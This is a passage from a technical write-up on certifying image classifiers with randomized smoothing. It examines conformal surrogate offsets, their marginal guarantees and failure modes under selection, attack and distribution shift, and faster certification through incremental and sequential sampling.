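For δ = 0.05, the certified radius is capped at about 1.64σ, or 0.41 at σ = 0.25. Ordinary certification also has a cap, but with 100,000 noisy evaluations it is 3.81σ. It can certify a radius of 1.64σ with only 135 evaluations if they all agree. If δ is 0.5 or more, nothing can be certified.

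The deduction is the same for all inputs in terms of probability, but not in terms of the radius, because Φ⁻¹ is steepest near 1:

| Surrogate top probability | Radius without offset | Radius with δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25σ | 0.13σ |
| 0.8 | 0.84σ | 0.67σ |
| 0.9 | 1.28σ | 1.04σ |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 1.55σ |
| 0.999 | 3.09σ | 1.64σ |

Uncertain inputs often make δ large, but subtracting it reduces the certified radius most for confident inputs. This would happen even with a perfect surrogate. If q_A always equalled the true probability, the residuals would contain only sampling error and the Clopper-Pearson margin. With 10,000 evaluations and β = 0.001, the margin is about 0.016 for an image with a probability near 1/2 and 0.0007 for an image on which all evaluations agree. The uncertain images would therefore set the offset that is also applied to the confident ones.

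A strict failure level makes the cap much lower. For CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues' offset was 0.02 at a total failure level of 25% and 0.40 at 1%. An offset of 0.40 caps every radius at 0.25σ.

### Offsets that vary with the input

The proof requires that the same function compute every residual from an input and its noise draws, but this function does not have to be a plain difference. The offset can therefore be small where the surrogate is accurate and large where it is not. Park and colleagues use only the constant offset.

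One option is to sort inputs into bins and calibrate each bin separately. According to *Distribution-Free Prediction Bands for Multivariate Functional Time Series*, this guarantees coverage within each bin if the bins are fixed in advance. For a surrogate, the bins could be ranges of q_A, such as 0.5 to 0.75 and 0.99 to 1, since q_A is known once the surrogate has run. If the surrogate rarely overestimates in the top range, the offset there could be far below 0.05. However, each bin needs its own calibration inputs, so four bins at γ = 0.0005 would need at least 7,996 in total.

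Conformal methods for regression often normalise the residuals instead, dividing each one by a scale s(x) that estimates how large the error tends to be at that input. If c is the j-th smallest of the normalised residuals, the offset at a new input is c · s(x). The earlier proof still holds with r(x)/s(x) in place of r(x).

A simple scale for a surrogate would be s(x) = 1 − q_A(x) + 0.001. If calibration gave c = 0.5, an input with q_A = 0.99 would get an offset of 0.0055 and a radius of 2.16σ, compared with 1.55σ under a constant offset of 0.05. An input with q_A = 0.6 would get an offset of 0.20 and no certificate. The 0.001 is needed because no Clopper-Pearson bound from 10,000 evaluations can exceed 0.9993. An input with q_A = 0.99999 therefore has a residual of at least 0.0007, about 70 times 1 − q_A.

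This scale works only if the surrogate's errors are small when its confidence is high. A surrogate that gives 0.99 to a class with a true probability of 0.2 has a normalised residual above 70, and a few such cases would make c very large. A second network, trained on other data to predict the size of the error, might provide a better scale. A related approach is conformalized quantile regression, which *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) describes as widely adopted. Here, it would involve training a network to predict a high quantile of the overestimate at each input, then correcting that prediction with the calibration set.

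We could also measure the residuals on the scale of the radius, as Φ⁻¹(q_A) − Φ⁻¹(L). The method would then subtract a constant from the radius instead of the probability. With a constant of 0.3σ, an input with q_A = 0.99 would keep a radius of 2.03σ, and the radius would no longer be capped at σΦ⁻¹(1 − δ).

We have to choose which version to use before looking at the calibration residuals. If we tried several scales on the calibration set and kept the one with the largest radii, we would favour a scale that happens to suit those inputs. The new input would then no longer be exchangeable with them, and the rank argument would fail.

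## What the offset guarantees and what it leaves open

CERTIFY's failure level α holds at every input, but the offset's failure level, β + γ, holds only on average over randomly drawn inputs and calibration sets. The offset can therefore fail every time on one kind of image and still meet its failure level.

### A rare group that always fails

Suppose the images from a vehicle's camera fall into three groups, and the surrogate gives the same output for every image in a group:

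| Group | Share of images | Surrogate top probability | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluttered scene, clear weather | 82% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Single object, clear weather | 15% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Fog | 3% | 0.90 | 0.65 |

The surrogate is exactly right in clear weather and 0.25 too high in fog. We calibrate on 1,000 images with 10,000 noisy evaluations each, and set β = 0.001 and γ = 0.049, for a total failure level of 5%. The offset is the 952nd smallest residual, which leaves 48 larger ones. Foggy images have the largest residuals, but the calibration set usually contains only about 30 of them, so the offset comes from the clear images. Their residuals consist of sampling error and the Clopper-Pearson margin, which makes the offset about 0.025.

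Images of single objects and foggy scenes both get a corrected probability of 0.875 and a certified radius of 1.15σ. The true radius is 1.28σ for single objects but only 0.39σ for foggy scenes, so every foggy image gets a false certificate. The overall failure rate is 3%, within the permitted 5%.

Certifying a foggy image again gives the same result, because q_A, δ and p_A are all fixed for a given input once we have set δ. If the vehicle waits at a foggy crossing and certifies the same view a thousand times, it gets a thousand false certificates. CERTIFY with α = 0.001 would produce at most one on average over the same thousand runs.

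A stricter failure level protects the foggy images but shrinks the radius for the others. With γ = 0.009, the offset is the 992nd smallest residual, which belongs to a foggy image and is about 0.27. The radius in fog falls to 0.33σ, which is valid, but the radius for single objects also falls, from 1.15σ to 0.33σ. The bound could still fail on every image in a group that makes up only 0.2% of images.

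### Why calibration alone cannot cover every input

Better calibration would not remove this problem entirely. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes exact guarantees for individual inputs as impossible without assumptions about the underlying distribution. According to *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025), any distribution-free method with such a guarantee for continuous inputs would have to return trivial prediction sets. For a surrogate, a trivial answer is a lower bound of zero.

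A continuous distribution almost never produces the same input twice, so the calibration set contains no observation at the new input. Without further assumptions, the surrogate's error there could be anything. CERTIFY avoids this problem because it runs f on noisy copies of the input it certifies.

Smoothing does provide one assumption of the kind that the impossibility results exclude. By the theorem behind the radius, Φ⁻¹ of a class probability changes by at most t/σ between two inputs at distance t. Samples at a calibration image therefore also bound the probabilities at nearby inputs. But even if all 10,000 evaluations agree at σ = 0.25, the certificate reaches only 0.8 from the calibration image. Two unrelated CIFAR-10 images are typically about 20 apart, so a new image will rarely be close enough to benefit.

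### Failures among certified inputs

Park and colleagues state in a corollary that, for an input with a positive radius, g returns the surrogate's class throughout the reported radius with probability at least 1 − β − γ. Someone who has just received a certificate might misread this as meaning that at most a share β + γ of certificates are false.

The proof does not establish this. It bounds the probability of failure over all inputs, including those that get no certificate. Let c be the certified share, meaning the probability that a new input gets a positive radius. Then

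P(false certificate | positive radius) = P(false certificate and positive radius)/c ≤ (β + γ)/c.

Park and colleagues do not state this limit, but it follows from their proof. In the camera example, the certified share is 18%, so the limit is 0.05/0.18, or 28%. The actual rate is 3/18, or 17%, more than three times the nominal 5%. The cluttered scenes never get a certificate, so they cannot get a false one, but they still count in the average, which keeps the overall failure rate at 3%.

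Failures also tend to be more common among certified inputs, because an input is more likely to pass the threshold when the surrogate overestimates its top probability. More generally, coverage can be far below the nominal rate for units selected because they look interesting (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024).

We can calculate the limit for some of the published experiments. Park and colleagues report the share of test images whose corrected top probability is between 0.5 and 0.75. When δ is above 0.25, no corrected probability can reach 0.75, so this share includes every certified image. The table includes FashionMNIST, a collection of small clothing pictures, and Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class version of ImageNet with smaller images:

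| Dataset | Total failure level | Offset | Certified share | Limit on failures among certified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 1% | 0.28 | 94% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.40 | 65% | 1.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 5% | 0.45 | 43% | 12% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 10% | 0.33 | 62% | 16% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 0.44 | 43% | 23% |

These are upper limits, and the actual failure rates may be much lower. The limit matters most on the harder datasets, where the surrogate certifies fewer images. If the certified share is no larger than β + γ, every certificate could be false without violating the guarantee.

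Sampling has the same weakness in principle. CERTIFY rarely issues a certificate for an input with p_A just below 1/2, but any certificate it does issue is false. Across a population, the share of issued certificates that are false can reach α/c, where c is the fraction of inputs certified. With α = 0.001 and c = 1/2, that is only 0.2%.

### Calibrating for the inputs that get certificates

Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, developed a conformal method for this selection problem. They cite a drug discovery dataset from which researchers selected compounds whose prediction set contained only the label "active". More than 30% of those predictions were wrong, although the nominal failure level was 1%. Selecting inputs whose lower bound is above 1/2 creates the same problem.

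Their method looks for calibration points that would have passed the same selection. For the surrogate, it would work as follows:

1. Compute the ordinary offset δ and note whether the new input gets a positive radius.
2. If it does, exchange it with one calibration image, recompute the offset, and check whether the calibration image would get a positive radius in its place. Repeat this for every calibration image.
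3. Keep the calibration images that pass. These form the reference set.
4. Compute a new offset from the residuals in the reference set, using the same rank rule as before.

Among inputs that pass the selection, the new residual is exchangeable with those in the reference set, so the rank argument applies again. Jin and Ren prove this for any selection rule that does not depend on the order of the calibration data. The exchange in step 2 requires the new input's unmeasured residual, but replacing one residual can move the offset by at most one place in the sorted list. Jin and Ren use this to derive a fast version that is only slightly more conservative than checking every possible value.

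The Clopper-Pearson guarantee holds at every fixed input, and the selection does not depend on the hypothetical noise at the new input. Selection therefore leaves β unchanged, and only γ must be recalibrated.

In the camera example, the reference set contains about 180 images, of which about 30 are foggy. With γ = 0.049, the new offset is the 173rd smallest of these residuals, which is about 0.27 and now comes from a foggy image. All single objects and foggy images keep a certificate with a radius of 0.33σ, and all these certificates are valid.

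Even with this repair, the guarantee covers all the inputs that passed the original selection, not the smaller group that keeps a positive radius, and the new offset may be large enough to remove some certificates. If a share s of the selected inputs keep their certificates, the failure rate among them can still reach (β + γ)/s. This is a smaller problem than before when s is close to 1.

The method also needs more calibration data, because the minimum size of 1/γ − 1 now applies to the reference set. With γ = 0.0005 and a certified share of 18%, it takes about 11,100 calibration images to obtain a reference set of 1,999. The guarantee is still an average, now over certified inputs, so a sufficiently rare group among them can still fail every time.

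Jin and Ren also discuss the false coverage rate, the expected share of selected units that their prediction sets miss, with the share set to zero when no units are selected. For a single new input, this rate is the probability that the input is both selected and missed, which any marginal guarantee already limits. The corollary's proof controls this same probability, so a low false coverage rate for one input at a time gives no assurance about the certificates that a user receives.

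### Variation between calibration sets

The marginal guarantee also averages over calibration sets, but a deployed system normally uses only one. If an unlucky set makes δ too small, the failure rate stays too high for as long as the system uses that offset.

For continuous residuals, we can calculate how much the failure rate varies. Let F be the distribution function of the residual at a random input. A new residual is at most δ with probability F(δ). Applying F to the M calibration residuals turns them into M independent uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, and F(δ) is the k-th smallest of these, where k is the rank of the residual that we use as the offset. As in the derivation of the Clopper-Pearson bound, this follows a beta distribution:

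F(δ) ~ Beta(k, M + 1 − k).

This is the coverage of the conformal step alone. The Clopper-Pearson step at the new input can add at most β to the failure probability. Setting a negative offset to zero can only raise the coverage.

For M = 1,000 and γ = 0.009, the rank k is 992. Coverage averages 992/1,001, or 0.991, across calibration sets, with a standard deviation of about 0.003, which is about a third of the permitted failure rate of 0.9%. About 46% of calibration sets have a failure rate above 0.9%, and one in twenty has a rate above 1.4%.

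The failure rate varies even more when the calibration set is the minimum size. With γ = 0.0005 and 1,999 inputs, one calibration set in twenty gives a failure rate of at least 0.15%, three times the intended rate. With 19,999 inputs, that figure drops to 0.08%.

A user can ask for more than a correct average. Suppose we want the failure rate to be at most γ for at least 95% of calibration sets. The failure rate exceeds γ exactly when no more than M − k of the M residuals fall in the top share γ of the distribution, so we need a k for which

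P(Bin(M, γ) ≤ M − k) ≤ 0.05.

For M = 1,000 and γ = 0.009, the smallest such rank is 997. Using the 997th smallest residual instead of the 992nd keeps the failure rate at or below 0.9% for about 98% of calibration sets. The minimum calibration set size also increases, from 1,999 inputs to about 6,000 for γ = 0.0005.

Statisticians call this kind of guarantee training-conditional. It can be achieved without assumptions about the distribution, unlike a guarantee at every input. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* lists a 2012 paper by Vovk among the works on such guarantees, and *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) is about them. Adding one to the surrogate method would be sensible, because choosing a higher rank requires no further computation. It would not help with the foggy images, which can fail every time even when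 the overall failure rate is exactly as intended.

### The surrogate's own answer under attack

A valid certificate at a clean image x covers g's answers within the radius, but the deployed system answers with the surrogate.

Suppose the surrogate returns "dog" for x with a certified radius of 0.3, and an attacker replaces x with an image x′ at a distance of 0.2. The smoothed classifier still returns "dog" at x′, but the surrogate could return "wolf". It is an ordinary network that runs once on the image it receives, and the theorem does not limit how quickly its output can change as the image changes.

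The corollary relates the surrogate's answer to g's at x and describes g near x, but it does not relate the surrogate's answer to g's at x′. It therefore does not establish Park and colleagues' claim that it turns the surrogate into "a deployable certified classifier". This limitation follows from the wording of the corollary, although they do not discuss it.

The system may even attach a positive radius to the wrong answer. If the surrogate's corrected probability for "wolf" is above 1/2 at x′, the system reports a certificate for "wolf" there, which is false because g returns "dog". The average over randomly drawn images doesn't protect against this error, because the attacker constructed x′ to cause it.

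The surrogate may be harder to fool than an ordinary network. Its internal features come from a classifier trained on noisy images, and if it also predicted the smoothed probabilities accurately at perturbed images, its predictions would change slowly, as those probabilities do. But its training targets cover only clean images, and Park and colleagues measure certified accuracy on clean test images. Attacking the surrogate within its certified radii would show how serious the problem is in practice.

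With sampling, the answer at x′ remains reliable because PREDICT's error limit of α also applies to perturbed images. A system could use the surrogate for the radius and PREDICT for the answer, but it would need to run some noisy evaluations for every input.

### Inputs that an attacker chooses

An attacker may also want the false certificate itself, for example to pass an inspection. The attacker then looks for any input where the surrogate greatly overestimates the top probability, and doesn't have to start from a particular clean image. In the camera example, the attacker only has to wait for fog to get such an input.

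With access to the surrogate, the attacker can search more efficiently. Suppose the search finds an image with q_A = 0.99 and p_A = 0.55. With δ = 0.05, the reported radius is 1.55σ, but the true radius is 0.13σ. The attacker picked this image for its large residual, so it is not exchangeable with the calibration images. The rank argument therefore does not apply to it, and a smaller γ does not restore the guarantee.

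Fresh sampling remains valid for such an image. The Clopper-Pearson bound holds at every fixed input, no matter why someone chose it, provided that the noise is independent of the choice. This condition matters when a system saves time by reusing one set of noise samples for all images, as Voráček and Hein did. An attacker who knows the stored samples can look for an image on which those samples give a misleading count. Drawing new noise after receiving the image prevents this.

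Zargarbashi and Bojchevski describe a robust conformal prediction guarantee that holds for every perturbation, up to a given size, of a randomly drawn clean input. The attacker can choose the perturbation but not the clean input, so the guarantee is still marginal and doesn't cover an attacker who can choose any input.

They describe two ways to obtain it. One bounds the conformal score in the neighbourhood of each test input, and the other bounds it around each calibration input. The second would suit a surrogate better because the extra work happens before deployment. For each calibration image, we would replace the ordinary residual with an upper bound on the surrogate's overestimate anywhere within distance r of that image.

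Smoothing provides half of this bound. If L is a lower bound on a class's probability at the calibration image, that class's probability is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(L) − r/σ) everywhere within distance r of the image. With L = 0.9 and r = 0.5σ, this is 0.78. We would also need an upper bound on the surrogate's output throughout the same neighbourhood, including where its top class changes.

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski mention that bounds on a network's output can come from a verifier, which is a program that analyses the network's internal structure, or from smoothing. Applying smoothing to the surrogate at deployment would bring back sampling. Without a useful upper bound, we could only assume that the surrogate's output might reach 1, and the offset would be too large to certify much.

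### When the input distribution changes

The guarantee depends on exchangeability between calibration and deployment inputs, as Park and colleagues point out, so it can fail even without an attacker. They suggest monitoring or recalibration when the distribution changes.

Suppose the share of foggy images in the camera example rises from 3% to 30% in winter, while the two clear-weather groups shrink in proportion. With the original offset of 0.025, the overall failure rate rises to 30%. The certified share rises from 18% to 41% because the surrogate is confident in fog. About 74% of certificates are now false. Someone who monitors only the surrogate's outputs would see more certificates and higher confidence, and could mistake this for an improvement.

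Such a change does not affect CERTIFY's failure level, although CERTIFY may abstain more often or report smaller radii.

Weighted conformal prediction is one possible response to a shift in the input distribution between calibration and deployment. Each calibration residual gets a weight w(x), the ratio of the input's probability density in deployment to its density during calibration. We weight the new input the same way but treat its residual as infinite because we have not measured it. The offset is the smallest value such that the residuals at or below it carry at least 1 − γ of the total weight.

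In the example, each foggy image gets a weight of 10 and each clear image a weight of about 0.72. The 30 foggy calibration images have 30% of the total weight, so with γ = 0.049 they determine the offset, which is again about 0.27. The weighting restores the marginal guarantee for winter conditions.

Weighting assumes that the distribution of inputs may change but the distribution of the residual at any given input does not. This assumption is easier to meet here than in ordinary prediction, where in many applications the relation between inputs and labels can change too. For a surrogate, the residual at a given input depends only on f, the surrogate, the noise level σ and the noise draws, so the assumption holds as long as the networks, σ and the number of evaluations stay fixed.

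The weights are harder to find for real photographs than in the example, which has only three groups with known shares. We would have to estimate the density ratio, for instance by training another network to distinguish old images from new ones, and the exact guarantee does not cover errors in this estimate. Reweighting also cannot reveal the surrogate's errors in conditions, such as snow, that never occur in the population the calibration set comes from.

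Uneven weights also reduce the effective size of the calibration set. The 1,000 weighted images in the example are worth about 285 equally weighted ones by a common measure, (Σw)²/Σw². At a stricter failure level, the method may certify nothing in fog. A new foggy image has a weight of 10 out of a total of about 1,010, or 0.99%, which is more than γ = 0.009 permits, so no finite offset is large enough.

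Recalibrating with new images from the current conditions requires neither estimating weights nor retraining the surrogate. With 1,000 images and 10,000 evaluations per image, it would take about 25 minutes for CIFAR-10 and three hours for ImageNet at the speeds Cohen and colleagues measured.

The new offset is valid only for inputs that are exchangeable with the new calibration images. If fog arrives suddenly, the system keeps using the old offset until the operator notices the change and collects enough new images. If the operator mixes images from before and after the change, the guarantee applies to that mixture, not to the current conditions. Using a small, recent sample lets the offset adapt faster, but it makes the failure rate more variable and rules out small values of γ.

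The operator has to check some certificates by sampling to notice a change soon enough. If 5% of certificates are false, a random check of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one false certificate. Recognising a false certificate takes enough noisy evaluations to show that the true probability is below q_A − δ, which is difficult when the overestimate is small. These checks can show that the offset no longer works, but they cannot validate the certificates issued before the operator noticed the change.

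## Corrections that keep a guarantee for every input

The conformal offset can fail every time on the same image because nobody runs f on noisy copies of that image before certifying it. A guarantee for every input requires either a proven bound on the surrogate's error at that input or some evaluations of f on noisy copies of it. Many inputs need far fewer than 100,000 evaluations, and a prediction can help decide how many. This reduces but does not remove the drawback that Park and colleagues raise in their review of faster certification methods, which is that the methods still run f on noisy inputs at test time.

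### Subtracting a proven error bound

Suppose we can prove that the surrogate overestimates the probability of its top class by at most η at an input x. Then q_A − η is at most p_A, and

R = σΦ⁻¹(q_A − η)

is a valid radius whenever q_A − η is above 1/2. The formula is the same as for the conformal offset, but a proven η has no failure level. It also holds for inputs that an attacker chooses.

A low training loss does not provide such an η. For exact targets, the cross-entropy loss exceeds its minimum by the Kullback-Leibler divergence D between the true and predicted probabilities. Pinsker's inequality limits the error at a single input to √(D/2), so D = 0.001 there would give η = 0.022. But training and testing measure only the average of D over many inputs.

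In the earlier camera example, the surrogate gave 0.90 in fog, where the true probability was 0.65. With two classes, D is about 0.23 for a foggy image. If 0.4% of the images are foggy and the surrogate is exactly right on all others, the average of D is only 0.0009. Subtracting 0.022 from the surrogate's 0.90 in fog would leave a radius of 1.16σ, three times the true radius of 0.39σ.

Generalisation bounds usually limit the average loss over new inputs, not the loss at each one, so they do not close this gap. The largest error on a test set is not a bound either, because the error may be larger at an untested input, and CLEVER's largest sampled gradient has the same problem. Approximation theorems show that some sufficiently large network comes within η of a continuous function on a bounded region, but not that training finds it.

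For inputs with very few dimensions, we can get a bound for every input by sampling on a grid. Take a classifier that receives two sensor readings between 0 and 1, with σ = 0.25. A grid of 101 × 101 points has a point within 0.0071 of every input. If we certify a radius R at a grid point, an input at distance t from that point has a certified radius of at least R − t. If each certificate has at most a one in ten million chance of failing, all 10,201 hold at once with probability above 99.8%. The bounds then hold even against an attacker who knows the grid, but the surrogate becomes unnecessary, since we can compute them from a table of the grid radii.

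The grid is infeasible for images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and a volume comparison shows that covering all possible inputs would take more than 10^3,700 balls of radius 0.8. A useful η for images would have to come from analysing the structure of f and the surrogate, so the method would no longer apply to arbitrary f.

### Measuring how often two networks disagree

Engineers often modify a network f after training to make it faster or smaller. Quantisation stores the weights with fewer digits, and pruning removes the smallest weights. The modified network f′ usually gives the same answers as f, but f's certificates do not automatically apply to it. *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2024) certifies f′ by measuring how often it disagrees with f under noise.

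Let L be a lower bound on the probability that f returns class A on noisy copies of x, and let ζ be an upper bound on the probability that f and f′ return different classes on the same noisy copy. If f returns A and the two networks agree, then f′ returns A too. So f′ can miss A only if f misses it or the networks disagree, and its probability of returning A is at least L − ζ. If this is above 1/2, the smoothed version of f′ has the certified radius

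R = σΦ⁻¹(L − ζ).

Both L and ζ come from Clopper-Pearson bounds. If L fails with probability at most α and ζ fails with probability at most α_ζ, the certified radius is invalid with probability at most α + α_ζ. This guarantee holds for each input because both bounds use evaluations at x.

The method saves evaluations because f and f′ rarely disagree, and a small probability takes fewer samples to estimate. Ugare and colleagues calculate that estimating a probability of 0.5 to within half a percentage point at 99% confidence takes 216,900 evaluations, whereas a probability of 0.05 takes 41,500. They also store the random seeds and f's answers from the original certification, so they can regenerate the same noise and run only f′ on it. The two bounds can share noise samples because adding their failure levels does not require the bounds to be independent.

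For example, suppose f returned A on 70,000 of 100,000 noisy copies, which gives L = 0.6955 at α = 0.001. We run f′ on 10,000 of these copies, and it disagrees with f on 10. The upper bound ζ at α_ζ = 0.001 is 0.0024, so f′ returns A with probability at least 0.6931 and has a certified radius of 0.505σ. If f′ also returns A on 70% of noisy copies, certifying it from scratch with 10,000 evaluations at the combined failure level of 0.002 would give 0.487σ, and reaching 0.505σ would take about 37,000.

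The method has no advantage when L is close to 1. Suppose f returned A on all 100,000 copies and f′ agrees on all 10,000 that we check. The incremental radius is then 3.17σ, but those 10,000 evaluations of f′ alone certify 3.23σ. Ugare and colleagues therefore switch to ordinary certification when L is above 0.99 for CIFAR-10 or 0.995 for ImageNet.

With weights quantised to eight-bit integers (int8) and σ = 1, they certified 500 CIFAR-10 images in 0.71 hours instead of 2.91, a speed-up of 4.1 for the same average radius. On ImageNet, the speed-up was 1.24 to 1.33. They measured the average speed-ups for other settings with smaller samples:

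| Dataset and network | σ | int8 | 5% of weights pruned | 20% of weights pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 0.25 | 1.29 | 1.35 | 1.04 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 0.5 | 1.77 | 1.83 | 1.23 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 1.63 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.5 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1.0 | 1.43 | 1.36 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 2.0 | 1.80 | 1.87 | 1.01 |

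More noise helps because it lowers the class probabilities. For ResNet-110, 36% of images were above the threshold at σ = 0.25, but only 3% at σ = 1.

Heavy pruning makes the method slower than starting again. With 20% of the weights removed, the average ζ on ImageNet was 0.07 to 0.09, compared with 0.006 for int8 quantisation. A ζ of 0.09 limits every radius to 1.34σ. A bound from 1,000 evaluations can't be much lower than 0.006, so the quantised network must have agreed with the original on nearly every copy.

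A large budget also removes the advantage, because the incremental radius can never exceed f's own. In a test on CIFAR-10, certifying f′ from scratch gave larger radii once the budget reached 75% of the original number of evaluations.

These speed-ups exclude the time to certify f, because both approaches start from a certified f. The method therefore suits someone who compares many versions of a network on a fixed test set. It does not help with a new image, which has no stored certificate. *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (2023) extends the method to models that work with both images and text.

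### Predicting how many evaluations to run

A prediction cannot make a certificate false if we use it only to choose the number of evaluations, n. We then run f on n new noisy copies and compute the Clopper-Pearson bound as usual. A bad prediction wastes evaluations or gives a small radius, but the bound holds for any n fixed before we draw these copies.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, choose the budget so that each input loses at most a set amount of radius compared with a full run. They proceed in four steps:

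1. Run f on a small pilot sample, 1% of the full budget, and compute a two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval for the top-class probability.
2. For each end of the interval, look up the smallest budget that keeps the loss of radius within the limit.
3. Take the larger of the two budgets and run the evaluations that are still missing.
4. Compute the lower bound and the radius.

The table of budgets depends only on the probability, σ, α, the full budget and the permitted loss, so the same table works for every image and network. With σ = 1, a full budget of 100,000, α = 0.001 and a permitted loss of 0.05, an input with a probability near 0.6 needs about 4,000 evaluations. An input on which all evaluations agree needs about 82,000, because Φ⁻¹ is so steep near 1 that lowering the bound on the probability even slightly reduces the radius a lot.

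On 500 ImageNet images at σ = 1, this reduced the certification time from 962 to 250 minutes. The average budget was about 26,000 evaluations. Giving every image 26,000 evaluations took the same time but lowered the average certified radius from 0.958 to 0.917, and one image lost 0.35 of its radius. It also certified no images at radius 3.5, since 26,000 evaluations cannot certify more than 3.47σ, while the input-specific budgets certified 13.4%. However, the input-specific budgets gave slightly lower certified accuracy at small radii, for example 40.6% instead of 41.0% at radius zero.

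The last step is flawed because Chen and colleagues include the pilot evaluations in the final count, although the pilot has already determined the sample size. They also choose the top class from the combined sample. The count is therefore not binomial with a fixed n and a class chosen in advance, so the standard proof does not apply. The effect is probably small because the pilot is small, but it is easy to avoid. We can use the pilot to choose the class and the budget, discard its counts, and compute the bound from new evaluations only. With a full budget of 100,000, this adds at most 1,000 evaluations per image.

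A surrogate could replace the pilot. In the foggy scene, the plan would then be based on a probability of 0.90 when the true value is 0.65. The new evaluations would still give a lower bound below 0.65 with probability at least 1 − α, whatever the surrogate predicted.

Seferis and colleagues derive a simple planning rule for the loss of radius. They insert the normal approximation to the lower bound into an algebraic approximation of Φ⁻¹. For probabilities of 0.8 and above, they find that the radius from n evaluations is roughly

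R_n ≈ (1 − 1.64z/√n) · σΦ⁻¹(p_A),

where z is the multiplier from the normal approximation, 3.09 for α = 0.001. Keeping the loss below 10% therefore takes about 2,600 evaluations, and keeping it below 5% about 10,300. The average certified radii that they measured show a similar pattern:

| Evaluations | Predicted share of the full radius | CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | ImageNet, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49% | 0.276 | 0.425 |
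| 1,000 | 84% | 0.430 | 0.663 |
| 10,000 | 95% | 0.501 | 0.875 |

Across all their networks, cutting the number of evaluations from 10,000 to 1,000 reduced the average radius by 13% to 30%, and cutting it to 100 reduced the radius by 45% to 56%. The loss of about 20% given in their abstract therefore fits a tenfold reduction in evaluations but not a hundredfold one.

The factor 1.64 is an average. Computed directly from the slope of Φ⁻¹, it lies between 1.3 and 1.7 for probabilities from 0.8 to 0.99, but reaches 3.0 at 0.999. The normal approximation also gives infinite radii when every evaluation agrees. Neither problem matters for planning, because the certificate still comes from the Clopper-Pearson bound, but both would matter if someone reported the predicted radius itself. Seferis and colleagues suggest assessing classifiers with as few as 100 evaluations per input and extrapolating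 to larger samples, but the extrapolated radius is an estimate, with no bound on the probability that it is too large.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence is sufficient

We could watch the results and stop when they are clear instead of predicting a budget, which saves many evaluations on easy inputs. In Voráček's example, the task is to decide whether a probability is above or below 0.4 when it is actually 0.5. After 1,000 evaluations, the chance of a wrong decision is only about two in a billion, so the other 99,000 evaluations in a standard run are almost entirely unnecessary.

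But the Clopper-Pearson guarantee holds only if we compute the bound once. Suppose a class has probability exactly 1/2, so that any positive radius is false, and we compute the bound at α = 0.001 after every evaluation, stopping as soon as it exceeds 1/2. Each check fails with probability at most 0.1%, but the probability that at least one fails between the 100th and the 100,000th evaluation is roughly 3%, by a standard approximation for random walks. If we keep sampling indefinitely, a false certificate is certain to appear eventually, by the law of the iterated logarithm.

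A confidence sequence solves this problem. It gives a new interval after every evaluation, and with probability at least 1 − α, all of these intervals contain the true probability. We can therefore stop at any time and for any reason, even because we are satisfied with the current radius. Voráček constructs confidence sequences in two ways.

One construction divides the failure level α among a series of checks. It computes an interval only when the number of evaluations reaches a power of two, 2^k, and gives that check a failure level of α/(k(k + 1)). These levels sum to α over infinitely many checks, so the Bonferroni argument covers all of them. Between checks, the last interval remains valid. If all 65,536 evaluations agree, the lower bound gives a radius of 3.55σ, compared with 3.71σ for a single planned check.

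The other construction sets up a betting game for each candidate probability p. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each evaluation, stakes a share q̂ of the current wealth on a hit and the rest on a miss. A hit multiplies the wealth by q̂/p, and a miss multiplies it by (1 − q̂)/(1 − p). If p is the true probability, the game is fair and the expected wealth stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. So once the wealth reaches 1,000, we can reject p at α = 0.001, no matter how often we have checked.

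Voráček sets q̂ = (H + ½)/(t + 1) after H hits in t evaluations. This estimate stays close to the observed frequency but is never 0 or 1, so no bet stakes everything on one outcome. The bets do not depend on p, so one sequence of bets tests every candidate value of p, and the values that are not rejected form an interval. If every evaluation is a hit, the lower bound exceeds 1/2 after 13 evaluations. A Clopper-Pearson test with a sample size fixed in advance needs 10, so being able to stop at any time requires three more evaluations. If all of 100,000 evaluations agree, the radius is 3.65σ, compared with 3.81σ for Clopper-Pearson.

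To test whether an input is robust at a chosen radius r, we compare the interval with Φ(r/σ). We stop with a certificate when the lower end is above this value, and without one when the upper end is below it. Voráček compared both constructions with an earlier method by Horváth and colleagues, which makes up to four planned attempts with 100 to 120,000 evaluations and divides α equally among them. For a CIFAR-10 network at σ = 1, the average number of evaluations per image was:

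| Radius | Four planned attempts | Divided failure level | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,976 | 635 | 531 |
| 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,557 | 2,169 |
| 2.0 | 4,623 | 2,670 | 2,130 |

Betting saved 40% to 73% of the evaluations. After Voráček retrained the network, betting saved only 17% to 47%, so the benefit depends on how many images lie close to the threshold. At radius 0.5 and σ = 1, the threshold is a probability of 0.691. An input with a true probability of 0.70 would need roughly 75,000 evaluations.

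These averages are for a yes-or-no answer at one radius. Finding the largest possible radius takes longer, because sampling must continue until the interval is narrow. In Voráček's tests, reaching a two-sided width of 0.01 took about 200,000 evaluations per image on average with either construction, and 769,000 with the four-attempt method. Stopping at a chosen width serves a similar purpose to Chen and colleagues' budgets, and the certificate stays valid even though the results determine the sample size.

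### Combining predictions with a few evaluations

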